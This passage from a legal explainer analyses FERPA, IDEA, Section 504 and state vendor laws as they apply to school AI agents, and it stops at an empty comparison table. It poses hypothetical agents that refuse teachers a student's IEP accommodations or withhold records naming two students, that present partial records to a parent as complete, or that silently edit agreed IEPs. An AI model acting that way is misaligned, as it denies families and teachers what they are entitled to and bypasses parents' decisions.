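It is harder to say whether the school "maintains" the document. In *Owasso*, the Supreme Court reasoned that education records are institutional records kept by a central custodian, such as a registrar. It also doubted that Congress meant to give parents a hearing over the grade on every spelling test. A school could make the same argument about prompts, since an assistant principal may type 60 of them in a day. In *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a federal trial court in California applied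 *Owasso* to emails and held that the agency maintained only those it had printed and put in the student's file. By that reasoning, a chat in a teacher's history isn't an education record until someone saves it to the student's file.

There are good arguments on the other side. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Owasso*, objected to requiring a central custodian. FERPA excludes notes in a teacher's sole possession, and Congress wouldn't have needed that exclusion if only central files counted. In a January 2026 letter to California's education department, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) took the view that a school maintains any record it keeps or preserves, regardless of the record's label or formality. A searchable database in which a vendor stores a year of transcripts for the district also resembles a registrar's files more than an inbox does.

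No court appears to have decided whether AI transcripts are education records. A letter that the agent writes and saves to the SIS almost certainly is one, and agent memory resembles such a letter. A note such as "Maya is missing Tuesdays for anxiety treatment", saved for use next month, is information about a named student that is being kept on purpose.

The sole possession exception doesn't cover an agent's memory if the district's administrators or the vendor's engineers can open it. A teacher who runs a model on her own laptop and keeps its notes there as a memory aid has a better claim to the exception, but she loses it if she shares the notes with a colleague.

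If agent transcripts did not count as education records, a district would have fewer documents to show parents, but FERPA would not protect what staff typed in from their own observation. Information the agent copied from the student information system (SIS) would still be protected, because it came from an education record. A district that treats stored transcripts about named students as education records does not have to separate the two kinds of information, but it has more work to do when a parent asks to see them.

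Deleting transcripts quickly reduces what can leak, and FERPA generally allows it. However, a school may not destroy a record while a request to inspect it is outstanding, so someone must be able to suspend automatic deletion for an individual child. In a letter, the US Department of Education also doubted that a school can escape FERPA by not creating a record if its only reason is to keep that record from parents. A rule that deletes all transcripts after 30 days is therefore easier to defend than a setting that stops recording whenever a conversation turns to gender or discipline.

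### Inspecting a record and correcting it

A school must let a parent inspect records within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of 45 days. It must also answer reasonable requests to explain the records. If the parent couldn't otherwise see them, for example because she lives in another state, the school must provide a copy or make other arrangements. It can't charge her for searching for the records. An agent could help explain an abbreviation on a discipline form, but its summary of the file can't replace the file, because the parent has a right to inspect the actual records.

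FERPA lets schools set the procedure for records requests. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the dispute described below, argues that a school may refuse a request that doesn't follow the procedure. That argument is weaker if the district invites parents to ask an agent about their children's records. A parent who types "I want to see his file" could reasonably believe she has made a request. If the agent forwards the message to the records office with the date, the deadline won't pass while the request sits in a chat history.

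When a record covers several students, a parent may see or hear only the information about her own child. For a report on a fight, the school would normally remove the other boy's name, his punishment and anything else that identifies him. But in a 2017 letter about a video of a hazing incident, the Department of Education said a parent may see the whole record if the school can't separate or redact the information about other students without destroying the record's meaning. An agent that refuses every record that names two students would therefore withhold too much. If everyone at school knows who was in the fight, an agent that rewrites the report as "another student hit him first" may still identify the other boy.

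Parents can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading, or that violates the student's privacy rights. Suppose an agent summarizes an eighth-grader's file for his new high school and lists "two suspensions for fighting." In fact he had one suspension for fighting and one detention for lateness. His mother sees the summary and asks the middle school to correct it.

The school must decide within a reasonable time. It can fix the summary, and should if the discipline file shows she is right. If it refuses, it must tell her she can have a hearing. The person who runs the hearing may be a school employee but can't have a direct interest in the outcome. The mother can present evidence and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The school must then give a written decision, with reasons, based only on the evidence at the hearing. A vendor's assurance that its summaries are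 usually accurate wouldn't help much, because the dispute is about what happened to one boy.

If the mother wins, the school must amend the record and inform her in writing. If she loses, she can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the disputed part of the record and include whenever it discloses that part. An agent can easily break this last rule. If her statement is a scanned attachment and the agent reads only the summary's text, it will repeat the disputed sentence without her objection.

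Parents can use the right to amendment to challenge how a grade or punishment was recorded, but generally not the decision behind it. It is unclear how this limit applies to an agent's prediction that a student is "at high risk of dropping out." A school might call the prediction an opinion, like a teacher's comment that a student lacks motivation. A parent could answer that the prediction is misleading if the file presents it as fact, especially if nobody at the school can explain how the software produced it.

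### Withholding records from parents

FERPA bars federal education money for any school or district that has a policy of denying parents the right to inspect records, or that "effectively prevents" them from using it. Withholding records from parents therefore carries the same ultimate penalty as leaking them. The Department of Education has prioritized enforcing parents' right of access since March 2025, mainly over records of students' gender identity.

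On January 28, 2026, the U.S. Department of Education found that California's state education department had violated FERPA by pressuring districts to hide student records from parents. Many were "gender support plans," forms that record details such as the name and pronouns a student will use at school. The Department described districts that kept the plans in "unofficial" files. Another district's form let students choose where to store their plan and indicated that parents could see only the main file. Other examples involved software. School administrators had asked Aeries, which makes a student information system, for ways to hide name changes from parents, and an official in Chula Vista described a code that kept parents from seeing those changes.

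The Department argued that FERPA covers any record directly related to a student, whatever its subject, and has no exception for unofficial files. Parents can see such records on request even if the child objects. The Department also argued that California had made districts afraid to comply by issuing guidance that told schools to respect students' wishes about disclosure and by suing districts that required staff to notify parents. One of those districts, Chino Valley, told the Department that state guidance was the main reason for filing systems hidden from parents. The Department demanded six corrective actions, including new notices, certifications from districts and Department-approved staff training.

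California sued on February 11, pointing out that the Department had not identified a single case in which a district refused a parent's valid request. It argued that FERPA does not require schools to volunteer information, as the Department itself had written in March 2025. The state law at issue, AB 1955, bars districts from requiring staff to disclose a student's gender identity without the student's consent, unless federal or state law requires disclosure. California also argued that the Department could not threaten the state with the loss of about $4.9 billion a year to impose duties that FERPA doesn't contain.

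The two sides disagree less about access to existing records than the lawsuit might suggest. On the day it sued, California told its districts that gender support plans are education records and that schools must give them to parents who make a valid request, wherever the plans are stored. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw FERPA at the Department for 21 years, said much the same in Chalkbeat's *Schools must share child gender identity info with parents* (2025). He said schools can't withhold written records that parents request, but don't have to notify parents or reveal what nobody has written down.

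California and the Department still disagree, mostly about what the state may encourage and what the Department may demand. California is right that FERPA gives parents access on request, and the Department's demand that the state allow "pro-parental notification approaches" seems to go further than that. But the fact that no request was refused is weaker evidence than California suggests. A parent who receives a file that looks complete has no reason to ask for the plan kept elsewhere, so a hidden filing system could "effectively prevent" access without anyone refusing it.

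On the day California sued, a judge temporarily barred the Department from withholding the money. The parties then reached an agreement in place of the planned hearing, and in April the court paused the deadlines for the government's response and for the exchange of evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *State of California v. U.S. Department of Education*, last updated on November 16, 2026, lists a conference set for November 3 but no ruling on whether California violated FERPA.

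Illinois Lawyer Now's *School Districts on Notice* (2026) explains that in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court found that parents challenging California's policies were likely to win on their religious-freedom and due-process claims. The ruling doesn't interpret FERPA, but a school that complies with FERPA could still violate a parent's constitutional rights by concealing information. State law can also require schools to volunteer information. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iowa and Indiana require schools to tell parents when a minor asks to change pronouns.

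On December 2, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that schools can't use FERPA to withhold gender-identity records from parents. According to the opinion, FERPA requires schools to provide these records "upon request" (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*). The opinion doesn't bind courts, but it indicates what the Department will argue in them. The Department had already sued the Kansas City, Kansas, school district in September, in what it called a "first-of-its-kind lawsuit" (Justice Department, 2026).

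A district that connects an agent to its records can create the same problem through the agent's settings. An instruction such as "never discuss counseling records with parents" is a written policy, and the agent will apply it to every family. Labels can have the same effect. Lumpkin reports that federal officials accused Anne Arundel County's schools in Maryland of violating FERPA by classifying gender identity as "confidential medical information" that staff could not share with parents, and that the district changed its rules. If an agent blocks every field labeled "confidential", the district has to check whom the label is meant to keep out.

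FERPA gives less guidance on what an agent may volunteer. When an agent writes to parents about a missing assignment, it might take the student's name from the "preferred name" field and reveal a name the student uses only at school. FERPA doesn't require the school to include that name in the email, but it doesn't forbid it either, since the parents could see the record anyway. Schools that keep such names private generally do it to protect students who haven't told their families. Before the agent sends anything, the district has to decide which name it should use, taking account of state law and the constitutional rulings.

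### "Everything you have on my child"

A mother logs in to her district's parent assistant and asks for everything it has on her 16-year-old son, Daniel. She is divorced from his father, but the login identifies her, the student information system lists her as a parent, and the school has no order revoking her rights, so she is entitled to inspect his education records.

The assistant probably uses the parent's portal account, which shows only Daniel's grades, attendance and schedule. If it presents these as his complete records, the answer is false and may stop her from looking further. A district-wide account would let the assistant find more, but a single error could then show her another family's records. The assistant should show her what the portal contains, explain that the school holds other records, and forward her request to the records office. The office then suspends automatic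 deletion of Daniel's records, including AI transcripts, and searches the other systems. The table shows how the office might handle what it finds.

| What the office finds | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's notes and special-education evaluations | Shows them | They are education records, whichever system holds them. |
| A gender support plan in a separate drawer | Shows it | Separate storage doesn't remove it from FERPA. |
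| A report of a fight between Daniel and another boy | Shows the information about Daniel | She may not see the other boy's information if the school can separate it. |
| A teacher's private memory aid that nobody else can see | May withhold it | The sole-possession exception applies. |
| A file that the school's law-enforcement unit created and keeps for law-enforcement purposes | May withhold it | FERPA excludes these files from education records. |
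| Staff emails about Daniel | Includes them, to be cautious | *Tulare* supports withholding emails outside his file, but the Department reads "maintained" more broadly. |
| A counselor's stored AI transcript, or an agent's memory entry about Daniel | Includes it, after removing other students' details | The status is unsettled, but the school or its vendor has kept the information. |
| A log showing that staff used the agent to open Daniel's file | Probably need not show it | FERPA doesn't require schools to record access by school officials, and the log may not directly relate to Daniel. |

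An agent can help the office search the records and mark other students' names for removal, but a person should check the result, because the agent may miss a nickname or remove something about Daniel. The office must make the records available within 45 days of the mother's message, even if no one notices it until later.

If Daniel's father makes the same request a week later, he is entitled to inspect the same records. The assistant can't refuse him on the grounds that the SIS lists the mother as the "primary" parent or that she has already seen the file.

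## What do disability laws require schools to share and to keep confidential?

FERPA lets a school share a student's records with staff who need them, but it doesn't require the school to. IDEA does require schools to share a child's IEP, at least with the people who have to carry it out. A district can therefore break federal law by keeping an IEP from a chemistry teacher who has to follow it, or by showing it to the wrong family. An AI agent that handles disability records can cause either violation.

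### The duty to inform teachers

The sharing rule, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.323 (d)* reproduces in full, requires the district to make a child's IEP accessible to each regular teacher, special-education teacher, related services provider (such as a speech therapist) and other service provider responsible for implementing it. The district must also tell each of them their own responsibilities and "the specific accommodations, modifications, and supports" the child must receive.

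Luis, a hypothetical tenth-grader with epilepsy and a reading disability, has an IEP that gives him time and a half on tests, software that reads questions aloud, and a quiet place to rest after a seizure. The district must give his chemistry teacher access to the IEP and tell her about these accommodations and which of them she has to provide. If she asks an agent about Luis and it answers only that he "has a support plan on file," she still won't know what to provide on test day.

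Schools must tell teachers about a student's accommodations even if the teachers don't ask. A teacher who meets 140 new students in August doesn't know which of them to ask about, so an agent that only answers questions isn't enough. An agent could do this job well by checking class lists each night and sending teachers the accommodations of any student who has joined their classes. The district would have to make sure the data was complete, because an empty accommodations field in the SIS might mean either that a student has none or that nobody has copied them from the case system.

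The rule doesn't mention substitutes. A long-term substitute is plainly acting as the regular teacher. A one-day substitute is responsible for little of the IEP. But if Luis has a test that day, she has to give him his extra time, so the sensible reading is that she needs to know about it.

The rule covers the IEP but not the rest of a special-education file. It doesn't entitle Luis's chemistry teacher to read his psychological evaluation, which may describe his parents' divorce. But a list of accommodations isn't enough, because she must have access to the full IEP, including how he is doing now and his goals for the year. If a district limits its agent to the accommodations field, teachers need another way to open the full document.

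Confidentiality does not justify keeping the plan from these teachers. IDEA's privacy rules let a district release identifying information to its own officials without parental consent to meet an IDEA requirement, and informing the teacher is one of those requirements.

### What IDEA adds to FERPA's privacy rules

Sections 300.610 to 300.627 of the IDEA regulations set out the confidentiality rules, many of which repeat FERPA. The rules generally allow a district to disclose an IEP without consent where FERPA would, so a vendor that meets the conditions of FERPA's school official exception can receive IEPs. But they also add several duties, and using an AI agent complicates most of these duties.

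One official in each agency must be responsible for keeping the information confidential. Everyone who collects or uses it must receive training in FERPA and the state's own policies. If a district gives all its staff an agent that can search IEPs, it must train everyone who uses the agent to do so, including an office clerk who has never handled an IEP before.

The district must also keep a current public list of the names and positions of employees who may have access to the information. When IEPs were kept in a locked cabinet, one school's list might have had a few dozen names. If an agent uses a district-wide token and could show any IEP to any of 600 employees, an accurate list would include all 600. A district that doesn't want to publish such a list has probably given the agent too much access.

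Another section requires the agency to record who else gets access, when and why. (FindLaw's index to the regulations lists this section as 300.614, and the list of employees as section 300.623(d).) The rule exempts only parents and the agency's authorized employees, while FERPA's version also exempts contractors who count as school officials. Going by this wording, a district must record an AI vendor's access to IEPs even where FERPA would not require it. It is less clear whether the district can make one entry when it connects the agent or must record every retrieval. The agent's logs could supply the fuller record if the contract gives the district a right to them.

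IDEA also gives parents a stronger right to see records. The district must meet the same 45-day limit, and it must also respond without unnecessary delay and before any IEP meeting or due process hearing. If Luis's mother asks on a Monday and his IEP meeting is on Thursday of the following week, the office has ten days at most. She can also ask for a list of the types of records the district keeps and where it keeps them. If transcripts of staff using the agent count as education records, the list should include the vendor's servers.

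Finally, the district must tell parents when it no longer needs the information to provide services, and must then destroy it if they ask. FERPA doesn't give parents this right. The district may keep a basic permanent record, including the student's name, grades and attendance. To destroy information, the district can physically destroy the record or remove the details that identify the child. Deleting the IEP from the case system isn't enough if the agent has saved a note about Luis's seizures in its memory, or if the vendor keeps a searchable copy. Parents may have reasons not to ask for destruction, since their child may need old evaluations as evidence when applying for disability benefits as an adult.

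### Students who have only a 504 plan

Section 504 protects students with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. That includes students with IEPs, but the law matters most for those without one, such as a girl with diabetes who checks her blood sugar during an exam. Its regulations require the school to meet her educational needs as adequately as it meets those of students without disabilities. A group that includes people who know her and understand her evaluation must decide her placement.

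They have no rule like IDEA's about informing teachers. Schools still have to inform teachers to achieve the required result, because a teacher can't let the girl check her blood sugar during the exam if he doesn't know she needs to.

| | IDEA, for a student with an IEP | Section 504, for a student without one |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Regulations require it and specify its contents | Regulations don't require one, though schools usually write one |
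| Informing teachers | An explicit duty | Implied by the duty to provide the accommodations |
| Privacy of records | FERPA plus IDEA's own rules | Mainly FERPA |
| Public list of staff with access | Required | Not required |
| Destruction at a parent's request | Required once the school no longer needs the information | Not required |
| Parents' access to records | Before any IEP meeting or hearing, and within 45 days | A right to examine relevant records, plus FERPA's 45 days |
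| Where parents can complain | State education department, due process hearing, then court | Federal Office for Civil Rights, Section 504 hearing, or court |

The looser rules make 504 plans harder for an agent to handle. Special-education staff usually write IEPs in a case system with set fields, but a 504 plan may be a two-page PDF in a counselor's folder. An agent that searches only the case system would miss the plan for the girl with diabetes and might tell her teacher that she has no accommodations. It should instead say that it hasn't searched the school's 504 plans.

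Section 504 can also apply when a school leaks confidential student information. If a teacher reads out the names of students with extra time and asks them to move to another room, the school has singled them out because of their disabilities. The students' parents could complain of discrimination as well as a FERPA violation.

### What happens when nobody tells the teacher

A parent whose child didn't get an accommodation can file a state complaint under IDEA, as can others, such as a teacher or an advocacy group. The state education department investigates and normally has 60 days to decide. The complaint can cover events from the year before it was filed. An Oregon Department of Education order on a complaint filed on January 23, 2025 covered events since January 24, 2024.

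The state can find a violation even if the child suffered no measurable harm. If the chemistry teacher never received Luis's accommodations, the district broke the sharing rule, whatever his grade. Where a district has failed to provide appropriate services, the state must address both the child's needs and the district's future services for all children with disabilities. The state might order make-up tutoring for Luis and require the district to show that every teacher has received the plans. The districtwide order matters more when an agent is involved, because a wrong permission setting probably affects every student with an IEP.

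A due process hearing is closer to a trial. A parent has two years to file from when she knew or should have known about the problem, and both sides can bring lawyers and question witnesses. One Utah hearing in December 2024 took four days, and the parents' witnesses included their son's sixth-grade math, social studies and orchestra teachers, according to the Utah State Board of Education. The hearing officer mainly decides whether the district denied the child a "free appropriate public education," IDEA's basic guarantee. A procedural mistake counts as a denial only if it impeded the child's right to that education, significantly impeded the parents' part in decisions, or deprived the child of educational benefit. Officers can order compensatory education, which is extra services to make up for what the child missed. The losing side can go to court.

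Courts don't treat every departure from an IEP as a denial of an appropriate education. In *Houston Independent School District v. Bobby R.* (2000), a school district had at times failed to provide some of what the IEP required for a student with dyslexia and attention deficit disorder. A federal appeals court held that parents must show more than a "de minimis," or trivial, failure and must prove that the district failed to implement substantial or significant provisions of the IEP. The court ruled for the district because it had followed the significant provisions and the boy's test scores had improved.

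In *Van Duyn v. Baker School District 5J* (2007), another appeals court adopted a similar test. A district violates IDEA if its failure to implement an IEP is "material," meaning more than a minor discrepancy between the services the plan requires and those the child gets. The student, who had severe autism, had complained of many shortfalls after he moved to middle school. An administrative judge had already ordered the district to fix a shortage of math instruction, and the appeals court found that the other shortfalls weren't material. The court added that a child doesn't have to prove educational harm, although a lack of progress can be evidence that a shortfall was material.

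One judge dissented in *Van Duyn*, arguing that judges are poorly placed to decide which parts of an agreed plan matter. The objection has some force for accommodations, which often look minor on paper. Failing to give a student ten extra minutes on a quiz is a small discrepancy from the plan, but a student who reads slowly may leave a third of the quiz blank without them.

Under either test, a pattern of failures matters more than a single mistake. If an agent refuses to give one substitute Luis's accommodations and he takes one quiz without extra time, a court would probably call the failure minor. If it withholds the accommodations from all six of his teachers from September to January, the failure looks material. The district could hardly blame the software, because the regulation makes the public agency responsible for informing teachers.

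A teacher who has the plan and ignores it can be ordered to pay damages. In *Doe v. Withers* (1993), a West Virginia jury ordered a history teacher to pay $15,000 for refusing to give a student with a learning disability the oral tests he was entitled to. The award depended on the teacher knowing what the student needed, so a teacher who was never told by the district or its agent would be hard to blame.

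Parents can also sue under Section 504, and these suits have become somewhat easier. In *Luna Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), the Supreme Court held that families don't have to go through IDEA's hearings first if they want a remedy that IDEA doesn't offer, such as damages. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), it held that students don't have to prove bad faith or gross misjudgment by the school. For damages, most courts still require deliberate indifference, which roughly means the school knew a violation was likely and did nothing. An undetected software fault usually wouldn't meet that standard, but it might be met if three teachers reported the fault in September and the district ignored it until spring.

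Confidentiality can come up in the same proceedings as disputes over a student's IEP. The Wyoming Department of Education (2026) published a hearing decision in a case whose issues included whether a district had failed to implement a student's IEP for nearly two years and whether it had disclosed the family's confidential information at a school board meeting.

### Using AI to write the plan

Teachers' use of AI to write IEPs has grown faster than districts have written rules for it. The best-known figures come from *Hand in Hand*, an October 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. In its survey, 57% of the 275 licensed special-education teachers in grades 6 to 12 said they had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. The share who used it to write plans in full rose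 from 8% to 15%. Another 28% used it to choose accommodations.

The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the rise, but a change in the question might explain part of it. The earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform," and the later one asked about AI, which could include older software. A teacher who had AI write just one plan would count toward the 15%, so that figure isn't the share of all plans written by AI.

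Of 336 parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan, 64% called this use of AI a good idea, as did 63% of students with such plans. In the same survey, 73% of these parents were concerned about student privacy, so many of them must hold both views.

AI appeals to teachers because it can save them time. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) profiles Mary Acebu, a special-education teacher in California who used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals for each student. She now drafts them with chatbots she customized in a tool her district had vetted, then checks everything. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that one district cut its preparation time by half, but that experts warned AI-written plans could break privacy laws without proper safeguards. One district's experience doesn't show how much time others would save, and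 a quick draft can take more time later if the teacher has to find its mistakes.

The evidence on the quality of IEP goals written with ChatGPT is modest but fairly encouraging. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, describes a study by Olivia Coleman and Danielle Waterfield in which experienced special educators rated goals that teachers had written with and without ChatGPT, with no statistical difference in the ratings. In a 2024 study from the University of North Carolina, raters preferred goals by teachers who had been taught to use ChatGPT over those by an untrained control group, although the training itself may have helped. Raters in both studies judged only the written goals, so neither study shows whether students learned more.

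The main legal worry is that AI will make plans generic. IDEA requires a plan tailored to the child, and in *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the plan must aim at progress appropriate to that child's circumstances. In a separate paper summarized by K-12 Dive, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a plan would probably fail IDEA's requirements if AI wrote it from little information about the student and a teacher didn't substantially revise it. Ariana Aboulafia, who led that work, told NPR that models built on pattern recognition are to some extent "inherently incompatible" with a process that requires individualization.

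That goes too far as a general claim, because teachers were writing generic plans long before they had chatbots. Blad reports that common IEP software offers drop-down menus of ready-made goals, and that Coleman, who is reviewing 1,100 plans from before consumer AI, can often tell when one teacher wrote several of them. A former teacher told the journalist Vesco that her son's IEP once arrived with another boy's name in it several times. The teacher who wrote it had more than 35 plans to write and had been copying and pasting, so the plan was generic and also disclosed another student's name.

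Using an agent to individualize an IEP can conflict with protecting the student's privacy. A teacher who follows the usual advice and gives a chatbot no identifying details will get goals that could suit any eighth-grader with dyslexia. An agent that can read the student's test scores, attendance and therapy notes could draft much more specific goals, but the vendor then receives some of the school's most sensitive records. CoSN's *A Three-Level Solution* discusses ways to draft IEPs with generative AI while limiting its access to identifying information. For a reading goal, a teacher can often give the model the student's reading level and recent progress data and leave out the name, diagnosis and family history. This reduces the exposure, though the remaining details may still identify the student.

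An agent's draft can also interfere with the parents' role. Parents are part of the IEP team, and the team can't just approve a plan the school has already settled on. In one Utah case, a hearing officer found that a school district had decided the placement of a student with autism in advance and had failed to write an appropriate IEP. The officer ordered the district to pay for an independent evaluation, hold an IEP meeting with a facilitator, and provide compensatory education, according to the Utah State Board of Education. AI played no part in the case as the state describes it, but a polished 20-page draft with goals and service hours may look final to a parent who first sees it at the meeting.

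Once the team has agreed on an IEP, an agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Changing an IEP requires another team meeting or a written amendment that the parent agrees to. In *M.C. v. Antelope Valley Union High School District* (2017), a district had changed the amount of vision services in a student's IEP without telling his mother, and said it was only correcting an error. A federal appeals court held that this violated IDEA. An agent that tries to correct an inconsistency between the accommodations page and the testing page could also change an IEP without telling the parent, and it might do so in hundreds of IEPs before anyone noticed.

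States disagree about how much of this to allow. Blad reports that Georgia's guidance advises against using AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* accepts AI tools but recommends that schools tell families when they use one to help write an IEP, and it leaves final decisions to the IEP team. Ohio's approach seems more workable because a ban is hard to enforce when teachers can use free chatbots at home. Coleman and Waterfield also recommend disclosing which parts AI wrote.

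### AI in the courtroom: *Wilkes v. Canyons School District*

Families use AI in these disputes too. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, reports that special-education complaints are increasing and that some educators suspect parents are writing them with AI's help, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In July 2026, a federally funded center on special-education disputes published a guide for parents who use AI.

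In Utah, the parents of a boy with autism sued after his school district ended his IEP in May 2023, at the end of fifth grade, and gave him a 504 plan instead. They alleged that teachers didn't carry out the plan's accommodations, that he began to fail classes, and that he eventually refused to go to school. He got an IEP again a year later, but the parents said the meeting with his new seventh-grade teachers was too short to make sure they understood his needs. The parents lost at a four-day hearing in December 2024. According to Utah's summary of what appears to be the same case, the district had delayed his evaluation by about six weeks, but the hearing officer found no denial of an appropriate education because the parents had withdrawn him before the school could carry out the new IEP.

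In *Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, AI became an issue because of the parents' 91-page complaint. Nobody alleged that AI had written the boy's plan. The district argued that IDEA's two-year limit barred claims about anything before October 16, 2022. To counter that argument, the parents' complaint cited three appeals court decisions that don't exist, and elsewhere it misstated the holding of a real one. The parents' lawyers didn't explain the three invented cases. They called the other mistake a "scrivener's error" and said their small team couldn't afford the major legal databases. The court noted that it had already admonished counsel for misusing AI in a suit against another Utah district, *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), where it imposed sanctions over two non-existent cases and a non-existent quotation.

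In its March order, the court dismissed the parents' constitutional claims and request for punitive damages, but allowed them to try again. It put off deciding the IDEA claim until it heard from the lawyers about the false citations, then ruled on May 14. In NASET's *June 2026* (2026), a journal for special-education teachers, the legal scholar Perry Zirkel reports that the court accepted the district's argument about the two-year limit because the parents had relied on invented cases. The court also ordered their attorney to pay the district $7,000 toward its legal costs.

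The parents therefore lost their IDEA claims about third and fourth grade, when the boy's progress had begun to stall. They could still challenge the decision to end his IEP, which fell within the two-year limit. Their Section 504 claim also remained because the district hadn't asked the court to dismiss it.

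## What do state laws and the federal children's privacy rule add?

FERPA and IDEA impose duties on schools. If a vendor uses students' grades to market test preparation, the Department of Education can threaten the district's funding but has much less power over the company. State legislatures have responded by regulating vendors directly. California passed the first such law, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), in 2014. More than twenty states have since passed similar laws, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), an advocacy group.

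SOPIPA applies to a company even if it has no agreement with a school, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SOPIPA Curriculum* (2016), a guide to the law. If a teacher signs her class up for a chatbot made for schools without telling the district, the company still has to comply. But SOPIPA exempts general-audience products, so it usually doesn't protect an IEP that she pastes into a consumer chatbot.

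### California

SOPIPA binds "operators", meaning companies that run an online service designed and marketed for schools and know that schools are its primary users. The version in force until the end of 2026, which Counsel Stack's *§ 22584* reproduces, forbids operators to sell student information, use it for targeted advertising, or build profiles of students for non-school purposes. They may disclose it only for listed reasons, and they must keep it reasonably secure and delete it when the school asks. The law applies to identifiable information that a school employee gives the operator, so it covers a teacher's typed prompt as well as the disability flag that an agent retrieves.

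A separate statute, Education Code 49073.1, regulates districts' contracts with companies that store or manage pupil records. According to Eduverse's *Required contract terms for pupil records*, these contracts must cover ownership and control of the records, breach notices, deletion and FERPA compliance.

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed AB 1159, which revises SOPIPA (now officially KOPIPA) and extends similar rules to colleges. The K-12 changes should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *AB 1159*, 2026), a company will be an operator if it designed *or* marketed its service for schools, even if schools aren't its main customers. The law is therefore more likely to cover the school edition of a general AI assistant. The definition also adds any "entity working on behalf of the operator", which probably includes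 the company that supplies an agent's language model.

AB 1159 bars operators from using covered information to train generative AI or "develop an artificial intelligence system." But the next subdivision still provides that none of these bans prevents an operator from using information to develop or improve its service. Read literally, that clause would cancel the training ban.

A court would probably reject that reading because under it the ban would prohibit almost nothing. The bill's history also supports rejecting it. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) show that lawmakers removed an exception for training that served a school purpose and benefited the school. In January, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an amendment to clarify that companies could train generative AI only on de-identified data. It is less clear whether a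 vendor "develops" an AI system by testing a new version of its agent on real transcripts without training on them.

AB 1159 also bars operators from collecting, using or keeping information about a student's immigration status, reproductive or sexual health, sexual orientation or gender identity, so an agent's connector may need to exclude some fields and documents. This could block too much, for example by removing a pregnant student's home instruction plan from her teacher's search results. But the law does not limit rights or requirements under IDEA, Section 504 or FERPA, so a vendor can't use it as a reason to keep an IEP from a teacher who has to follow it.

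Enforcement has been rare. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *AB 1159*, a campaign page by the bill's sponsor, counts one action in the nearly ten years when only the attorney general could bring one. The new law lets students who suffer actual damages sue for at least $500 per violation. They must first give the company 60 days' notice, and the company can generally defeat the suit by fixing the problem in that time.

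### New York

New York regulates both schools and vendors through Education Law 2-d and the Part 121 regulations. According to the text in the New York State Education Department's *Personally Identifiable Information Part 121 Terms* (2019), those regulations cover any outside party that receives student data under a written agreement, including a click-through one, with no exemption for general-audience products. If a district gives student records to a general-purpose assistant under a contract, the assistant's provider is a "third-party contractor" even if it did not design the product for schools.

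Contractors may not sell student data or use it for a "commercial or marketing purpose." The definition includes using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students." The words "to students" most naturally limit only "market", since nobody develops a product "to" someone, so the ban would also cover using the data to improve a tool that only staff use. A vendor could argue that "to students" limits the whole phrase and that this use is therefore permitted, but it still could not use the data for any purpose its contract doesn't explicitly authorize.

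Each contract must include a parents' bill of rights and a plan for data security and privacy. The district must also publish on its website a supplement that explains what the contractor will use the data for, how subcontractors will protect it, and what will happen to it when the contract ends. Contractors must encrypt the data and follow the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Their subcontractors, including any separate company that supplies the language model, have the same data-protection duties.

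Part 121 also requires districts to minimize the student information they collect, process and transmit. FERPA has no such general rule. If a teacher asks for one student's quiz average and the connector sends the model the whole class's disability flags, the district has a compliance problem in New York, even if the vendor qualifies as a school official under FERPA and the flags never appear in the answer.

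New York sets short deadlines for reporting breaches. According to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, a contractor must tell the district within seven days of discovering a breach. The district then has 10 days to tell the state's chief privacy officer and, in most cases, 60 days to tell families. A contractor that fails to notify the district faces a penalty of up to the greater of $10 per student or $5,000, subject to a cap. For 10,000 students, that could be $100,000. For other violations, the maximum penalty starts at $1,000. Vendors may worry more about losing access to the data, since the privacy officer can bar a contractor from the affected district's data for up to five years under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 8 § 121.11*.

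### Illinois

Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) began as a law much like California's SOPIPA. Amendments that took effect in July 2021 added duties for public schools and the State Board of Education. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0516* closely follows SOPIPA in its prohibitions on vendors, its exemption for general-audience products, and its permission for vendors to use information to improve their own services.

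The act requires a vendor to have a written agreement before it receives any student information from a public school, and the school must post the agreement online within 10 business days. The agreement must list the types of data involved and state that the vendor is a FERPA school official under the school's direct control, though FERPA still requires the school to have that control in practice. It must also cover how the parties will divide the costs of a breach and when the vendor will delete the data. Each school needs a policy on which employees may sign such agreements, and an agreement that violates the act is void. A teacher who clicks "I accept" on a new agent may therefore have no valid agreement.

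Schools must also publish a list of the subcontractors that may receive student information, but vendors need to update their lists only twice a year. If an agent's vendor switches to another company's language model in August, parents may not learn of it until January.

Under the Illinois act, parents can inspect their child's information, get a copy and have factual errors corrected, whether the school or the vendor holds it. The state's attorney general enforces the act under the Illinois consumer-fraud statute.

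| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
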